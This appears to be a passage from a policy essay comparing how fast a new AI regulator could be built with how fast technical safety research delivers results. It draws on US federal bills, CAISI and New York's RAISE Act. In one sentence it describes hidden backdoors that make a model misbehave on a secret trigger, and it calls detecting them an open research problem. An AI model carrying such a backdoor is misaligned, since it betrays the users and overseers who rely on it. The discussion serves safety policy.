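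The plan calls for a cap in January 2027, six months before the law in the example, so companies would have to agree to it or another authority would have to impose it. An auditor has a narrower job than a regulator and might be quicker to set up, but it would still need access to records that AI companies guard closely.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would pause the most advanced AI development until a new regulator, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, is ready. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, says the pause would last until the department is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, so it could oversee models that companies use only internally. The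 bill would also permanently ban superintelligence.

Under this bill, a slow start would mainly hurt the companies, because they would have to wait for the regulator. At the CFPB's pace, the wait would be at least two years, and probably longer because the department would also have to write its rules. The department would face heavy pressure to declare itself ready, and the TSA's unchecked screeners show what can happen when an agency has to meet a deadline regardless of the consequences. Someone would also have to enforce the pause before the department existed. Ordinary prosecutors could probably do some of this, since the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

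The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight.

A more modest option is to build on CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in statute but give it no regulatory powers. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, it would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

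Licensing auditors could save time, because several organisations could hire and train people at once. But the centre would first have to decide who qualified, and the auditors would need many of the same scarce experts as the centre. As of July the two representatives had not introduced the bill. Most Democrats objected that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws too broadly, which left the bill with little chance in that Congress.

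Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that this could change suddenly if "some scary thing happens". Congress has responded to crises this way before, creating the TSA ten weeks after the September 2001 attacks and the audit regulator after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Preparing a regulator could therefore be worthwhile even while it has little support, since a crisis would leave little time to design one.

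### New York's head start

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The state put its new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, an existing regulator. The office got its first full-time employee about nine months after Hochul signed the act, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 21 September 2026).

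Seven weeks after that announcement, the office opened a registration website. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

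On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also investigate possible harms from AI and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

New York will be able to enforce the law a little over a year after signing it, even though hiring started slowly. The job is fairly small at first, since the office can begin by registering a few large companies and receiving their reports, but it may soon grow. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed organisations and possibly limit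 computing power. An office with few staff would find this work much harder than registration.

Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and California will designate and oversee outside organisations that check AI risks. These schemes could give a future federal regulator experienced people to hire, or compete with it for them.

### Is technical safety work any faster?

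The sceptical argument also depends on technical work producing results sooner than a regulator could. Some technical work does, such as testing by the British AI Security Institute, which can find a weakness in a model's safeguards within hours. The developer may then fix it before release.

Other technical work is slow. CAISI and Scale AI took 20 months to produce their first benchmark together, only four months less than the CFPB took to bring its first case. IFP describes building tests for hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a secret trigger, as an open research problem, and nobody can say when researchers will solve it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are "not on track" to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Someone who rejects a regulator because it would take two years should also reject research projects that would take as long.

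AI will probably speed up research much more than it speeds up government, since it can run experiments overnight but can't shorten the time a company is legally allowed to answer the evidence against it. But the same tools also speed up work on making models more capable, which brings the deadline closer. And a safety method helps only if companies use it. If a method is expensive or delays a release, it may take a regulator, or at least the threat of one, to get every developer to adopt it.

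Regulation and research also compete less than the argument suggests. Most lawyers and legislative staff who could help create an agency couldn't do technical safety research instead. Larsen and Dean's plan would increase such research by using outside pressure to move computing power towards it. Regulation and research compete mainly for people who can test frontier models, whom the Council on Foreign Relations calls the scarcest resource apart from access to the models themselves.

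The argument therefore works best as career advice for a few technical researchers who expect AI to overtake them in 2027. Even they could join an institute that already tests models and start work without waiting for a new law.
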